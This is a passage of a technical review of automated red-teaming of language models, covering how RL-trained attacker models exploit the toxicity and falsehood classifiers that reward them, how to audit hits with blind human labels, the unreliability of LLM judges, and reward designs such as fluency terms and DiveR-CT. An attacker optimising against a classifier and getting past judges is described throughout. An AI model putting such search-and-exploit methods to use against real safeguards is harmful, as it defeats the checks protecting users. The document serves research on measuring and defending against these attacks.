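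On both readings, the F1 score for toxic replies is 0.66, not 0.81, and GPT-4 and the classifier agreed on 76% of the replies, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

Neither reading shows whether the search exploited the classifier, because the figure pools replies from optimised and unoptimised methods. Separate tables for the zero-shot and curiosity-driven prompts would have shown whether GPT-4 rejected a larger share of the hits from the optimised prompts.

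### Having people label the outputs blind

In blind labelling, the raters don't know a reply's score or which method produced it. The researcher mixes hits with low-scoring replies so the raters can't assume most of what they see is harmful. At least three people rate each reply against a written definition. They should see the prompt, but the researcher should tell them to judge only what the reply adds.

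Imagine a search that has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 3,100 are hits. Raters label a random sample of 200 hits and confirm 120, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068,

or about 7 percentage points. Multiplying the hit rate of 31% by 60% gives a corrected rate of about 19%, with a margin of 2 points.

This corrected rate leaves out harmful outputs that the classifier missed. To estimate how many there are, the raters also label 200 of the 6,900 outputs that scored below the threshold, and find 4 harmful.

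| | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 3,100 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 1,860 |
| Low-scoring outputs | 6,900 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 138 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 1,998 |

The estimate rises to 20%, give or take 2.5 points. Because the raters found only four harmful outputs in the low-scoring sample, the true number of missed outputs could plausibly be from about 50 to 350. Even if they had found none, there could still be about 100 harmful outputs among the 6,900. Sampling the two groups separately gave a smaller margin of error than spreading 400 labels at random over all the outputs, which would have given about 4 points. At 30 seconds per reply, three raters need ten hours in total to each label all 400.

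The same table gives the classifier's error rates on this search's outputs. It caught 1,860 of an estimated 1,998 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 93%, and flagged 1,240 of 8,002 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 15.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using such rates in a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

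true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here the formula gives (0.31 − 0.155) / (0.93 − 0.155), or 20%, which matches the direct count. A researcher who has labeled outputs from one run can use the formula to correct the flagged share in another, provided the error rates are the same in both.

A search can easily break that condition. If a researcher had taken the error rates from a test set on which the classifier caught 90% of harmful texts and flagged 2% of harmless ones, the formula would have raised the estimate from 31% to 33%, although the true rate is 20%. The labelled sample therefore has to come from the search's own outputs.

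The margins above cover only sampling error, not differences between runs. When Hong and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with four random seeds, it found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9. An audit of any one of those runs would be very weak evidence about the others.

### Comparing with prompts that no search optimised

Blind labels show how many of the search's hits are false positives, but not whether the search made false positives more common. To find that out, raters also have to label hits from zero-shot prompts sent to the same target, mixed in with the search's hits so that the raters can't tell them apart.

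Suppose the raters confirm 60% of the hits from 10,000 zero-shot prompts and the same share after the search. The equal shares don't prove that the search avoided exploiting the classifier. If the search produced more hits, it also produced more hits that the raters rejected.

| | Zero-shot prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 500 | 3,100 |
| Share confirmed | 60% | 60% |
| Harmful hits | 300 | 1,860 |
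| False positives | 200 | 1,240 |
| Share of harmless outputs that the classifier flags | about 2% | 15.5% |

The search found six times as many harmful outputs, but it also made the classifier more than seven times as likely to flag a harmless one. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 2%, the raters would have confirmed about 92% of the optimised hits. A successful search should raise the confirmed share, so even a constant share suggests that the search found more of the classifier's errors.

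The comparison doesn't show why the classifier made more errors. The attacker may have exploited a quirk, such as the classifier flagging refusals that repeat the request, or it may have moved to sensitive subjects on which the classifier is always less accurate. Reading the false positives usually shows which happened. If the target is safe, there may also be too few zero-shot hits to compare, since a hit rate of 0.5% yields only 50 hits from 10,000 prompts.

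### How well language models replace the raters

Because human labels are slow and expensive, researchers often use a language model as the held-out judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open models trained to judge harmfulness on 100 replies, half of them labelled harmful by a majority of three people. They then had another model rewrite the replies as stories without changing the content. When people labelled the rewritten replies, their verdicts were the same as before, but some of the judge models' verdicts changed.

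| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Missed when told as stories | Harmless replies flagged | Flagged when told as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With 50 replies of each kind, 2% is a single reply, so only the larger changes mean much. The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, missed 12 more harmful replies when they were told as stories. Rewriting the replies as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it classified every harmful reply as safe when Eiras and colleagues altered the replies to mislead the judges.

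A judge's false positives and false negatives both matter when checking a search's hits. A judge that flags 12% of harmless replies will confirm about 12% of the hits even if none of them is harmful. If the judge misses harmful content written as a story, a search that found harmful replies could look like one that only exploited the classifier.

Some published checks of a judge against people are too weak to reveal such errors. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people called 136 of 300 outputs unsafe while GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, and describes the two as closely consistent. But these totals are compatible with agreement on anywhere from about 5% to 95% of the outputs, so a useful check compares the verdicts on each output.

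Comparisons of that kind give mixed results. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared people's verdicts with those of two judges on replies from five targets. Llama Guard labeled many harmless replies unsafe. A judge based on a GPT model made that mistake much less often, but its verdicts matched people's poorly on two of the targets. With two newer judges, the measured success rates differed by about 30% on two targets. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), several judges' verdicts on individual replies were only moderately correlated, and the paper warns against treating the success rate measured by one judge as the true rate.

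*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This is mildly encouraging for toxicity, which is often explicit. However, the study had no human labels. It measured how consistent the judges were with themselves and each other, and judges can be consistent even when they are wrong.

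The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4-6 as a judge with 12 differently worded sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. On the same replies from DeepSeek V3, the measured rate of harm ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For GPT-4.1's replies, it varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from rephrasing rather than from deliberate changes to the judging procedure. The judge never called a reply to a harassment request harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about how wording affects verdicts on real abuse. There were also no human labels to determine which wording is most accurate.

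Changing the definition may have less effect than a researcher expects. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges unusual safety policies, such as ones that counted as safe something judges normally label unsafe. The judges mostly kept applying their usual standard. They did use new facts, and explanations of recent slang improved their accuracy. A researcher who tells a safety judge to count only insults may therefore still get verdicts on safety in general.

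### Judging text that attacks produced

These tests mostly use ordinary replies, but a held-out judge has to classify the output of a search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on that kind of text. The researchers sent 100 of HarmBench's requests to four open models in five ways, from asking directly to optimising the prompt against a judge's score. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. A reply counted as harmful if it at least partly complied with the request, even if its instructions would not work. The raters had to pass a quiz, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them.

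The raters found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, which is 22%. The paper prints 78% beside that count and 22% beside the count of harmless replies, but these percentages appear to be swapped, because the paper also reports fewer replies at each higher level of harm.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half harmful and half harmless. On average the judges did only slightly better than guessing. They included Llama Guard 3, which had been right 92% of the time on the unaltered replies in Eiras and colleagues' test. Changing the score threshold for calling a reply harmful did not help. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The 48% was for the attack that directly optimises a judge's score.

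The test contained only replies that had passed one judge, and StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to classify. The results therefore don't show that judges are near chance on all text. But this filtering makes the test realistic for a held-out judge, which has to separate true hits from false ones among replies that another classifier selected.

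The study also measured how often the judges made the same mistakes. Three of the judges were right on 51%, 54% and 59% of the replies overall, but on only 23%, 17% and 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. Their accuracy would not have fallen if the judges had erred independently. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human raters, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem.

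Correcting for false positives can also change which attack looks best. The correction multiplies an attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful, as in the audit above. In the example that *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts at each request. It had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

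People's ratings of the flagged replies showed no clear trend as the attacks were optimised. If the attacks had increasingly exploited the judge, the ratings should have fallen. But most of the attacks did not optimise a judge's score, so this is weak evidence about searches that do. The researchers suggest that the attacks mainly stop the model from refusing and don't make its replies more harmful once it complies.

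### What a report of a toxicity rate must state

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a success rate is an estimate, and that readers can't compare two rates without knowing what each one estimates. For example, what a rate estimates depends on the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and a prompt succeeds when any of 50 replies is flagged, a target that never writes anything harmful will have a success rate of 64%. If a separate classifier instead picks one of the 50 replies and the judge rates only that one, the rate can't be higher and will usually be lower.

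For others to check a toxicity rate, the report needs to state:

- the definition of harm that the raters used, and whether they saw the prompts;
- the classifier that guided the search, with its version and threshold, and any other model that helped select the outputs;
- the number of outputs, hits and distinct hits, and how many attempts counted as one trial;
- for a language model used as a judge, the model and the exact text of its instructions, as Zhang recommends;
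- how many hits and low-scoring outputs people labelled, how the researcher drew the samples, whether the raters were blind to the scores, and how often they agreed on individual outputs;
- the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on this search's outputs, or a justification for using rates measured elsewhere;
- the raw and corrected rates with their margins of error, and which sources of chance the margins cover, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises;
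- the same figures for unoptimised prompts sent to the same target;
- the result of every run, including those that found little;
- where other researchers can obtain a random sample of the hits, with their scores and labels.

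## Training a classifier on human labels of the target's own outputs

An audit finds a classifier's errors only after the search has run. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, instead built a new classifier for each target before searching. In one experiment, they trained it on human labels of the target's own outputs. They objected to ready-made classifiers because the training text may look little like the target's output, and because a developer hardly needs the search if a classifier can already detect the failures.

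### Filtering instead of searching

A developer with a working classifier can use it to remove bad text from the target's training data or block bad replies before users see them. Casper and colleagues argue that red-teaming with the same classifier then adds little.

The argument is hard to rebut if the search and the filter share a threshold as well as a classifier, because the filter would then block every hit, including both the insult to the neighbour and the complaint about the kettle. The harmful replies that still reach users are the ones the classifier misses, and a search guided by that classifier can't find them either.

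Hong and colleagues would rather find the target's failures before release, and fine-tune it to make them rarer, than filter its replies afterwards. A service that rejects a reply has to generate another, which takes computing time, and it may never generate one that passes.

If the classifier flags a share *f* of the replies to a prompt, the service needs to generate 1/(1 − *f*) replies on average to get one that passes. That is 1.04 replies at 3.7%, the average rate for the zero-shot questions of Perez and colleagues, and 20 replies at 95%. At 100%, the service never gets a reply that passes. The objection therefore matters mainly for prompts that nearly always draw flagged replies, and a service can decline to answer those. The output filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) doesn't need a second reply, because it scores a reply while the target is still writing it and cuts it off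 once the score exceeds a threshold.

A search is useful even when a filter exists. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can leave the filter out, whereas fine-tuning on the search's results changes the model itself. A search can also improve the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* used a language model to write new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks, and added them to its classifiers' training data.

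The filtering argument also applies to Casper and colleagues' own method. Once they have built a good classifier for the target, a developer could filter with it and skip the search. They accept this, and count the labelled data and the classifier as results of the method, along with the attack prompts. They did not test how well such a filter would work.

### From sampled text to a trained attacker

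The method has three steps, which give the paper its title.

The researchers first sample a large amount of text from the target, then choose a varied subset for labelling. They represent each sentence by the target's last-layer activations at the sentence's last token. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing text. The K-means algorithm groups sentences with similar activations, and the researchers sample from every group. Suppose one group contains 9,000 sentences about cooking and another contains 1,000 about neighbours. A random sample of 200 sentences would include about 20 about neighbours, while a sample drawn equally from the two groups would include 100.

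This gives the labellers more of the target's rarer kinds of text, but the share of harmful sentences in the sample no longer estimates the target's base rate.

In the second step, the researchers read the sample, decide which labels it needs, and have people apply them. Harmful text is usually scarce, so a paraphrasing program rewords examples until the labels are balanced. The researchers then train five versions of RoBERTa as classifiers and use them together.

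In the third step, they train GPT-2 Large as the attacker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. The reward has two parts. The first is the classifiers' logit for the harmful label, which is the raw number a classifier computes before converting it into a probability. With two labels, a probability *s* corresponds to a logit of

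log(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

The logit is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 2.2 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Like the logarithmic reward of Perez and colleagues, it has no upper limit.

The second part rewards variety, to prevent mode collapse. The target turns each prompt in a training batch into a list of numbers, and the attacker earns more when these lists point in different directions. For two lists *u* and *v*, the measure is the cosine distance,

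1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 0 for identical prompts. Hong and colleagues describe this term as rewarding variety in the target's replies, but Casper and colleagues define it on the prompts. It compares only prompts in the same batch, so an attacker can reuse an old prompt in a later batch without losing reward, which the curiosity-driven method discourages.

### A toxicity run without human labellers

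Casper and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2-xl, a base language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used an existing toxicity classifier, trained on one of Jigsaw's public comment collections, in place of human labellers. This let them rate any number of outputs, but it means the run doesn't test human labels.

They generated whole paragraphs without a prompt and split them into 80,000 sentences, because sampling one sentence at a time would have produced too many opening sentences. They counted a sentence as toxic if the stand-in scored it 0.1 or more, well below the usual 0.5, but under 1% of the sentences qualified. The five new classifiers were trained on these labels. On validation sentences held back from training, they correctly classified 76% of the toxic sentences and more than 99% of the non-toxic ones.

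The researchers trained two attackers. On average, the stand-in classified 31% of the target's continuations of the attackers' prompts as toxic, more than 30 times the original rate.

That increase shows that a search guided by five imitations of a classifier can also raise the scores the original gives. But the original is not a held-out judge, because the imitations learned from its labels and probably share its mistakes. Both attackers settled on repetitive strings of words about men, women, gay people and the police, subjects on which toxicity classifiers are known to make mistakes.

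The paper prints ten hits chosen at random from those the stand-in flagged. Some are clearly hateful or violent, including one that calls gay people sinners and one that calls for executions. Another hit only dismisses "a silly notion" and begins a sentence about what men are taught. Ten fragments are too few to estimate what share of the hits are real abuse, but they suggest the search found both harmful text and false positives.

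Without the variety term, the attacker wrote little except "would" and "you", and none of the replies counted as toxic. This collapse is odd because an attacker normally repeats whatever earns a reward. The five classifiers may have rewarded the nonsense even though the stand-in did not, or the training may have failed.

### Twenty thousand labelled statements

The second experiment used human labels. Its aim was to make the target, text-davinci-002 (a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters), write false statements.

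Casper and colleagues collected statements by giving the target short openings such as "A weird fact:". They trained a classifier to tell the target's sentences from human-written factual claims, and discarded the 15% that looked least like such claims. They also dropped sentences that contained pronouns or numbers or had fewer than four words. They could not access the model's activations through OpenAI's service, so they clustered the sentences using embeddings from a separate text encoder.

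The result was CommonClaim, a set of 20,000 statements, each labelled by two paid workers. They judged what a typical adult would think, so the labels record common knowledge, which sometimes differs from the truth. For example, the statement that camels store water in their humps counts as true because many people believe it. A search for statements labelled false therefore can't find popular misconceptions, just as a toxicity search can't find harm that most raters overlook.

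The researchers had planned to use only the labels "true" and "false". After reading the target's output, they added "neither" for statements, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", that were opinions, vague, ungrammatical, lacking context or not widely known. With only two labels, a classifier has to label every sentence true or false, even one that makes no claim, and an attacker could exploit that by producing nonsense that the classifier happens to label "false".

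The workers agreed on 60.5% of the statements. For 27.7%, only one chose "neither", and for 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false". Casper and colleagues combined each pair of labels into one.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) provide a figure that helps break these numbers down. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of whether language models represent truth internally, they kept only the CommonClaim statements that both workers had labeled "true" or both had labeled "false", then removed true ones until the two groups were the same size. That left 4,450 statements, so both workers must have chosen "false" for about 2,225, or 11% of the collection. The other shares can be calculated by subtraction.

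| The two workers' labels | Share of statements (approximate) | Combined label |
|---|---|---|
| True and true | 43% | True |
| True and neither | 17% | True |
| False and false | 11% | False |
| False and neither | 11% | False |
| Neither and neither | 6% | Neither |
| True and false | 12% | Neither |

About half of the "false" statements have a vote for "neither". Nearly two-thirds of the "neither" statements were labeled that way because the workers contradicted each other, and many of those are probably disputed claims rather than opinions or fragments. Agreement between workers is also modest, given that two workers choosing labels at random, at the same overall rates, would have agreed about 42% of the time.

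Some statements are doubtful even though both workers gave them the same label. Marks and Tegmark cite "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which CommonClaim labels true, and warn that the statements can be ambiguous.

They and later researchers have mostly dropped the "neither" label because they needed clear cases. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the same 4,450 statements to study how models represent truth when told to deceive. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps "neither" as a third label in its own datasets, but applies it when the model's knowledge gives too little support to both a statement and its negation. That definition suits the study of a model's beliefs, but for a red-teaming reward, the more useful category is text that makes no claim at all.

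### Three searches for false statements

To test the human labels, Casper and colleagues ran the same search with classifiers trained on two other sets of labels.

The first set was CREAK (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the source of the human-written claims used in the filtering. It contains about 13,000 claims about people, animals, companies and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. Each crowd worker chose a subject and wrote one true and one false claim about it, such as that someone can drive from California to New York in under two hours. The claims are therefore true or false by design, and none came from the target. Casper and colleagues used 11,547 of them.

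For the other set, ChatGPT-3.5-turbo labelled the 20,000 CommonClaim statements, choosing from the same three options as the human workers. The researchers trained two attackers on each set of classifiers, and the table gives averages.

| | CommonClaim | CREAK | ChatGPT labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training text | The target | Crowd workers | The target |
| Source of the labels | Paid workers | The claims' writers | ChatGPT |
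| Accuracy on true statements | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 44% | 75% | 63% |
| Accuracy on "neither" | 19% | No such label | 58% |
| Target's statements classified as false before the search | 30% | 61% | 17% |
| Replies classified as false after the search | 74% | 95% | 76% |
| Content of the printed replies | Fragments about American politics | Profanity and garbled accounts of violence | Text about sexual violence, and code-like nonsense |

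All three searches looked successful by their own classifiers' scores, but two of them had failed. ChatGPT's labels gave the largest rise, 59 percentage points, compared with 44 for CommonClaim and 34 for CREAK.

The replies looked very different. With CREAK, one attacker learned to write strings of obscenities and insults, and the target continued in the same style. The other attacker wrote openings that resembled crime reports, and the target added violent details that made little sense. With ChatGPT's labels, one attacker also wrote about sexual violence, while the other produced text about computer functions that shorten strings. Casper and colleagues found no tendency towards false claims with either set of labels.

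These replies were false positives because the search was meant to find falsehoods, though a red team looking for toxic text might have counted some of them as successes.

CREAK's instructions may explain why offensive text got through. Onoe and colleagues told workers not to write anything harmful to a person or group, and asked for false claims that were plausible. A classifier trained on CREAK would therefore have seen little abuse or nonsense, but it still had to label such text true or false.

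### Whether the human labels made the difference

Casper and colleagues conclude that human labels were key, and that the "neither" label gave the attacker a reward that was harder to exploit. The CREAK run is good evidence for the narrower claim that a classifier trained on other people's text can do badly on the target's. Before any search, the CREAK classifiers called 61% of the target's statements false, while people had labelled only 22% false. Even if the classifiers had caught every false statement, nearly two-thirds of their flags would have been wrong.

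But the CREAK run can't show why, because CREAK differs from CommonClaim in the source of its text, the number of labels, its size and its standard of truth. Training on CommonClaim without the "neither" statements would have shown how much that label contributed, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

The ChatGPT run is the closer comparison because it used the same statements and the same three options. Its attackers still exploited the classifiers, so labelling the target's own text and including a "neither" option isn't enough to prevent exploitation.

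Human judgement may not have been the decisive difference. ChatGPT agreed with the combined human labels on 54% of the statements, not far below the 60.5% agreement between workers. ChatGPT and the workers disagreed most about the statements that the workers labelled false, of which ChatGPT called about a quarter false and half "neither". ChatGPT was also asked only whether a statement was commonly known to be true or false, while the workers had definitions and more than a dozen examples, and had passed a six-question test. Better instructions might have closed some of the gap, and results from a 2023 chatbot are weak evidence about later models.

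Choosing by accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong classifier. The classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels recognised 63% of false statements, and those trained on human labels recognised 44%. Each figure measures agreement with the classifier's own set of labels, so the higher one may only mean that ChatGPT's labels are easier to predict. More importantly, the validation statements were ordinary output from the target, and both attackers moved far from such output. High accuracy on validation data is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will withstand a search. Casper and colleagues write that accuracy mattered less than whether the classifier gave a suitable reward.

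The CommonClaim classifiers may also have had trouble with text that makes no claim. They classified 30% of the statements as false, while people labelled 22% false. In validation, the classifiers recognised 44% of false statements, so correct verdicts account for about 10 of the 30 percentage points. The other 20 points must be statements that people had labelled true or "neither". At the validation error rates, the classifiers would have misjudged true statements amounting to 6 points and "neither" statements amounting to 15, so they must have called almost all of these false. This estimate is rough because the 20,000 statements include the training data, on which the classifiers probably did better. But if it is nearly right, the classifiers called most "neither" statements false, and the "neither" label did little to stop such statements from being rewarded.

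### Political fragments as hits

The CommonClaim attackers produced prompts almost entirely about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia. The target's replies mentioned subjects common in political misinformation, such as election hacking, and Casper and colleagues count this as a success.

They checked whether the classifiers could have learned about politics directly from the labels. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans, one mentioned Democrats, one mentioned Obama and one concerned Russia and politics. They inferred that the classifiers had generalised to recognise political falsehoods with almost no political examples.

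The same check supports a less favourable explanation. If the training data contained almost no politics, the attackers had moved to text unlike most of what the classifiers were trained on, where a high score may have nothing to do with falsehood. The CREAK attackers came to produce profanity in a similar way.

The printed replies are inconclusive. A few come close to making absurd claims, such as that Republican candidates would starve voters or kill opponents. Most are broken fragments. One, about a review of a Supreme Court nominee, stops mid-sentence, and another has candidates buying steroids before the text becomes nonsense. Workers were instructed to label sentences "neither" if they were ungrammatical or lacked context, so they would probably have rejected most of these hits.

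Casper and colleagues judged the replies themselves, by reading examples and by using their own classifier. They report that the CommonClaim classifier doesn't classify the printed hits from the CREAK and ChatGPT runs as false. They don't report how the CREAK and ChatGPT sets of classifiers scored the political replies from the CommonClaim run. If those classifiers also didn't classify the replies as false, the result would show only that each attacker had learned to exploit its own classifier.

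A blind check would have cost only about $130 at the study's minimum wage. At 20 seconds per label, two workers could both have labelled 200 replies from each of the three searches in less than seven hours of total work. The study also used two attackers per set of labels, which is very few given how much Hong and colleagues' results varied between runs of one method.

Training on human labels of the target's own text is still a plausible way to reduce exploitation, especially when that text differs from what existing classifiers were trained on. But the experiment by Casper and colleagues is weak evidence that such labels prevent exploitation. It concerned false statements, and they did not compare human labels with a ready-made classifier in a search for toxicity.

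A toxicity classifier trained this way would need its own equivalent of CommonClaim's "neither" label. One possibility is a label for replies that contain offensive words but abuse no one, such as refusals that repeat the request, replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and complaints that swear about an object. The labellers could choose such categories after reading the target's output, as was done for CommonClaim.

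### The cost of labelling

Casper and colleagues paid their workers at least $20 an hour but did not report a total. The 20,000 statements needed 40,000 labels. At 20 seconds each, these would take 222 hours and cost about $4,400 in wages, not counting the labelling company's fee. Onoe and colleagues spent roughly $4,000 to have crowd workers write all of CREAK, paying 60 cents for each pair of claims and their explanations.

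Labelling for toxicity could cost far more, because a classifier needs examples of what it is meant to recognise. More than a fifth of the CommonClaim statements were false, so 20,000 statements supplied over 4,000 examples of falsehood. The table shows the wages needed to find 1,000 toxic outputs by labelling outputs at random, with two labels per output and the same pay and speed.

| Base rate | Outputs to label | Hours of work | Wages |
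|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 111 | $2,200 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,111 | $22,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 11,111 | $222,000 |

The method is therefore most expensive for safe targets, where ready-made classifiers produce the largest share of false positives. Sampling from clusters may help if toxic text forms its own groups. Paraphrasing the toxic examples already found produces more of them, but it can't add kinds of abuse that are missing from the sample. A researcher could also use an existing classifier to choose which outputs people label, but the new classifier's training data might then leave out the harmful text that the existing one misses.

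### Later classifiers and searches

Meta's researchers largely avoided this problem by provoking harmful replies before labelling began. To train *Llama Guard*, they took prompts from an existing collection of conversations about harmlessness and had an internal version of Llama answer them, producing both refusals and replies that complied. Meta's red team then labelled 13,997 prompts and replies, marking each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigning each a category. The team judged 53% of the replies unsafe, so the researchers had thousands of both safe and unsafe replies. They used three-quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing.

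This is close to Casper and colleagues' second step, though Meta built one classifier for general use rather than for a single target. The training data may also help explain why, in Lee and colleagues' searches against Llama 2, the hate-speech classifier misclassified refusals as abuse and Llama Guard did not. Llama Guard was trained on labelled refusals written by a closely related model, while the hate-speech classifier was trained on short posts. But Llama Guard is also a much larger model with a different definition of harm, so the comparison can't show how much the labels contributed.

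Hong and colleagues tested the variety reward from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* but combined it with a ready-made hate-speech classifier, so their experiment doesn't test the value of human labels of the target's own outputs. Other searches also use general-purpose classifiers. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Llama Guard and Perspective API among the models that could judge the target's replies. In *Active Attacks* (2025), the attacker's reward comes from a toxicity classifier that takes both the prompt and the reply as input.

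*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses GPT-4.1, with written scoring guides, to score the search's own outputs, however strange they become. In the failed run with ChatGPT's labels, by contrast, ChatGPT labelled ordinary statements before the search, and small classifiers trained on those labels then scored the attacker's results. ChatGPT was never given the code-like text that the classifiers labelled false, and it might well have labelled that text "neither". The failed run is therefore evidence about classifiers that imitate a language model's labels, and much weaker evidence about using the language model itself as the reward.

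## Rewards and constraints that are harder to exploit

New human labels can reduce a classifier's errors. Researchers have also changed how the search uses the score, or what produces the score, so that the attacker gets less reward for finding an error.

### Rewarding fluent prompts

In their GFlowNet search, Lee and colleagues multiply the toxicity reward by the prompt's likelihood under the starting model, partly because simple filters can block unnatural prompts. The likelihood also guards against classifier errors. If a string of unrelated words confuses the classifier and earns a high score, its low likelihood reduces the total reward.

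Fluency can far outweigh differences in the toxicity reward. Across Lee and colleagues' three example requests for help with wrongdoing, the logarithm of the toxicity reward varies by at most 0.05 and the log-likelihood by as much as 62, so fluency alone determines the ranking.

The strength of the safeguard depends on β, the constant that sharpens the toxicity reward. Suppose an odd prompt has a log-likelihood of −83 and always scores 1 for toxicity, while a fluent prompt has a log-likelihood of −26. With the likelihood at full weight (γ = 1) and β at 0.1, the fluent prompt gets the higher total reward if its toxicity score is above 0.003. With β at 0.01, its score must be above 0.57.

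Lee and colleagues call the errors that a much smaller β would expose "potentially spurious modes of the toxicity classifier", and expect the starting model to assign low probability to the prompts that trigger them. It does so for gibberish, but a classifier can also misjudge replies to ordinary sentences. The refusals that fooled the hate-speech classifier were replies to grammatical requests, which were found by a search that used this same fluency term. The term scores only the prompt, so it can't separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

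Lee and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 1. They measured the variety of the prompts and, using the search's own classifier, the hit rate, but they did not measure the share of false positives. The gradient search of Wichers and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of fluency. With a fluency term, its success rate rose from 12% to 62% when an independent classifier scored only the replies. No person rated those replies, and the result comes from one target.

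### Meeting a threshold instead of maximising the score

An attacker that only has to reach a certain score has less reason to look for the texts that the classifier overrates most. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a search on this idea in *DiveR-CT*. They argue that the difference between scores of 0.83 and 0.96 hardly matters, and that people might even find the lower-scoring reply more toxic.

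Their attacker maximises the variety of its prompts, with the usual KL penalty, on condition that the average score of the replies is at least *c*. Training handles the condition with an adjustable weight λ:

maximise E[variety reward + λ(*s* − *c*)].

Training raises λ when the average score is below *c* and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average is above *c*. A second condition of the same kind keeps the prompts from turning into gibberish.

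In the earlier example, replies about neighbours score 0.7 on average and replies about kettles score 0.8, so an attacker that maximises the score moves towards questions about kettles. With *c* at 0.7, questions about neighbours are good enough, and the attacker can focus on varying them.

However, the condition applies to the average score, so replies above the threshold don't all get the same reward. As long as λ is above zero, a reply that scores 0.96 gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.83. In effect, the method uses a weighted sum of score and variety and sets the weight automatically, and the attacker can make up for low scores with a few very high ones.

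Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven search. They adjusted the weight on the score in the curiosity-driven search to give similar hit rates.

| Search | Hit rate | Variety of wording (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 |
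| Curiosity-driven, full weight on the score | 86.8% | 0.57 |
| DiveR-CT, *c* = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 |
| DiveR-CT, *c* = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 |
| DiveR-CT, *c* = 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 |
| Zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.53 |

DiveR-CT produced more varied prompts than the curiosity-driven search at every level, but most of the gain on this measure came from aiming for a lower hit rate, which the curiosity-driven search could also do. Another measure of wording showed a wider gap at the middle level, with 0.96 for DiveR-CT and 0.56 for the curiosity-driven search.

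The DiveR-CT paper tested for exploitation by rescoring the results with a hate-speech classifier that the search had not used. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a much lower hit rate on the new classifier than on its own. The other searches' hit rates dropped a lot when they aimed for a high hit rate and less when they aimed for a moderate one. At the lowest level, the new classifier flagged more than the old one. DiveR-CT kept a higher hit rate on the new classifier at all three levels. This fits the argument that a search finds fewer of the classifier's errors when it is under less pressure to raise the score.

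The choice of test classifier weakens the evidence. The classifier's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, suggests that its developers built it for Danish, but the experiment was in English. If so, its labels may be a poor measure of harm.

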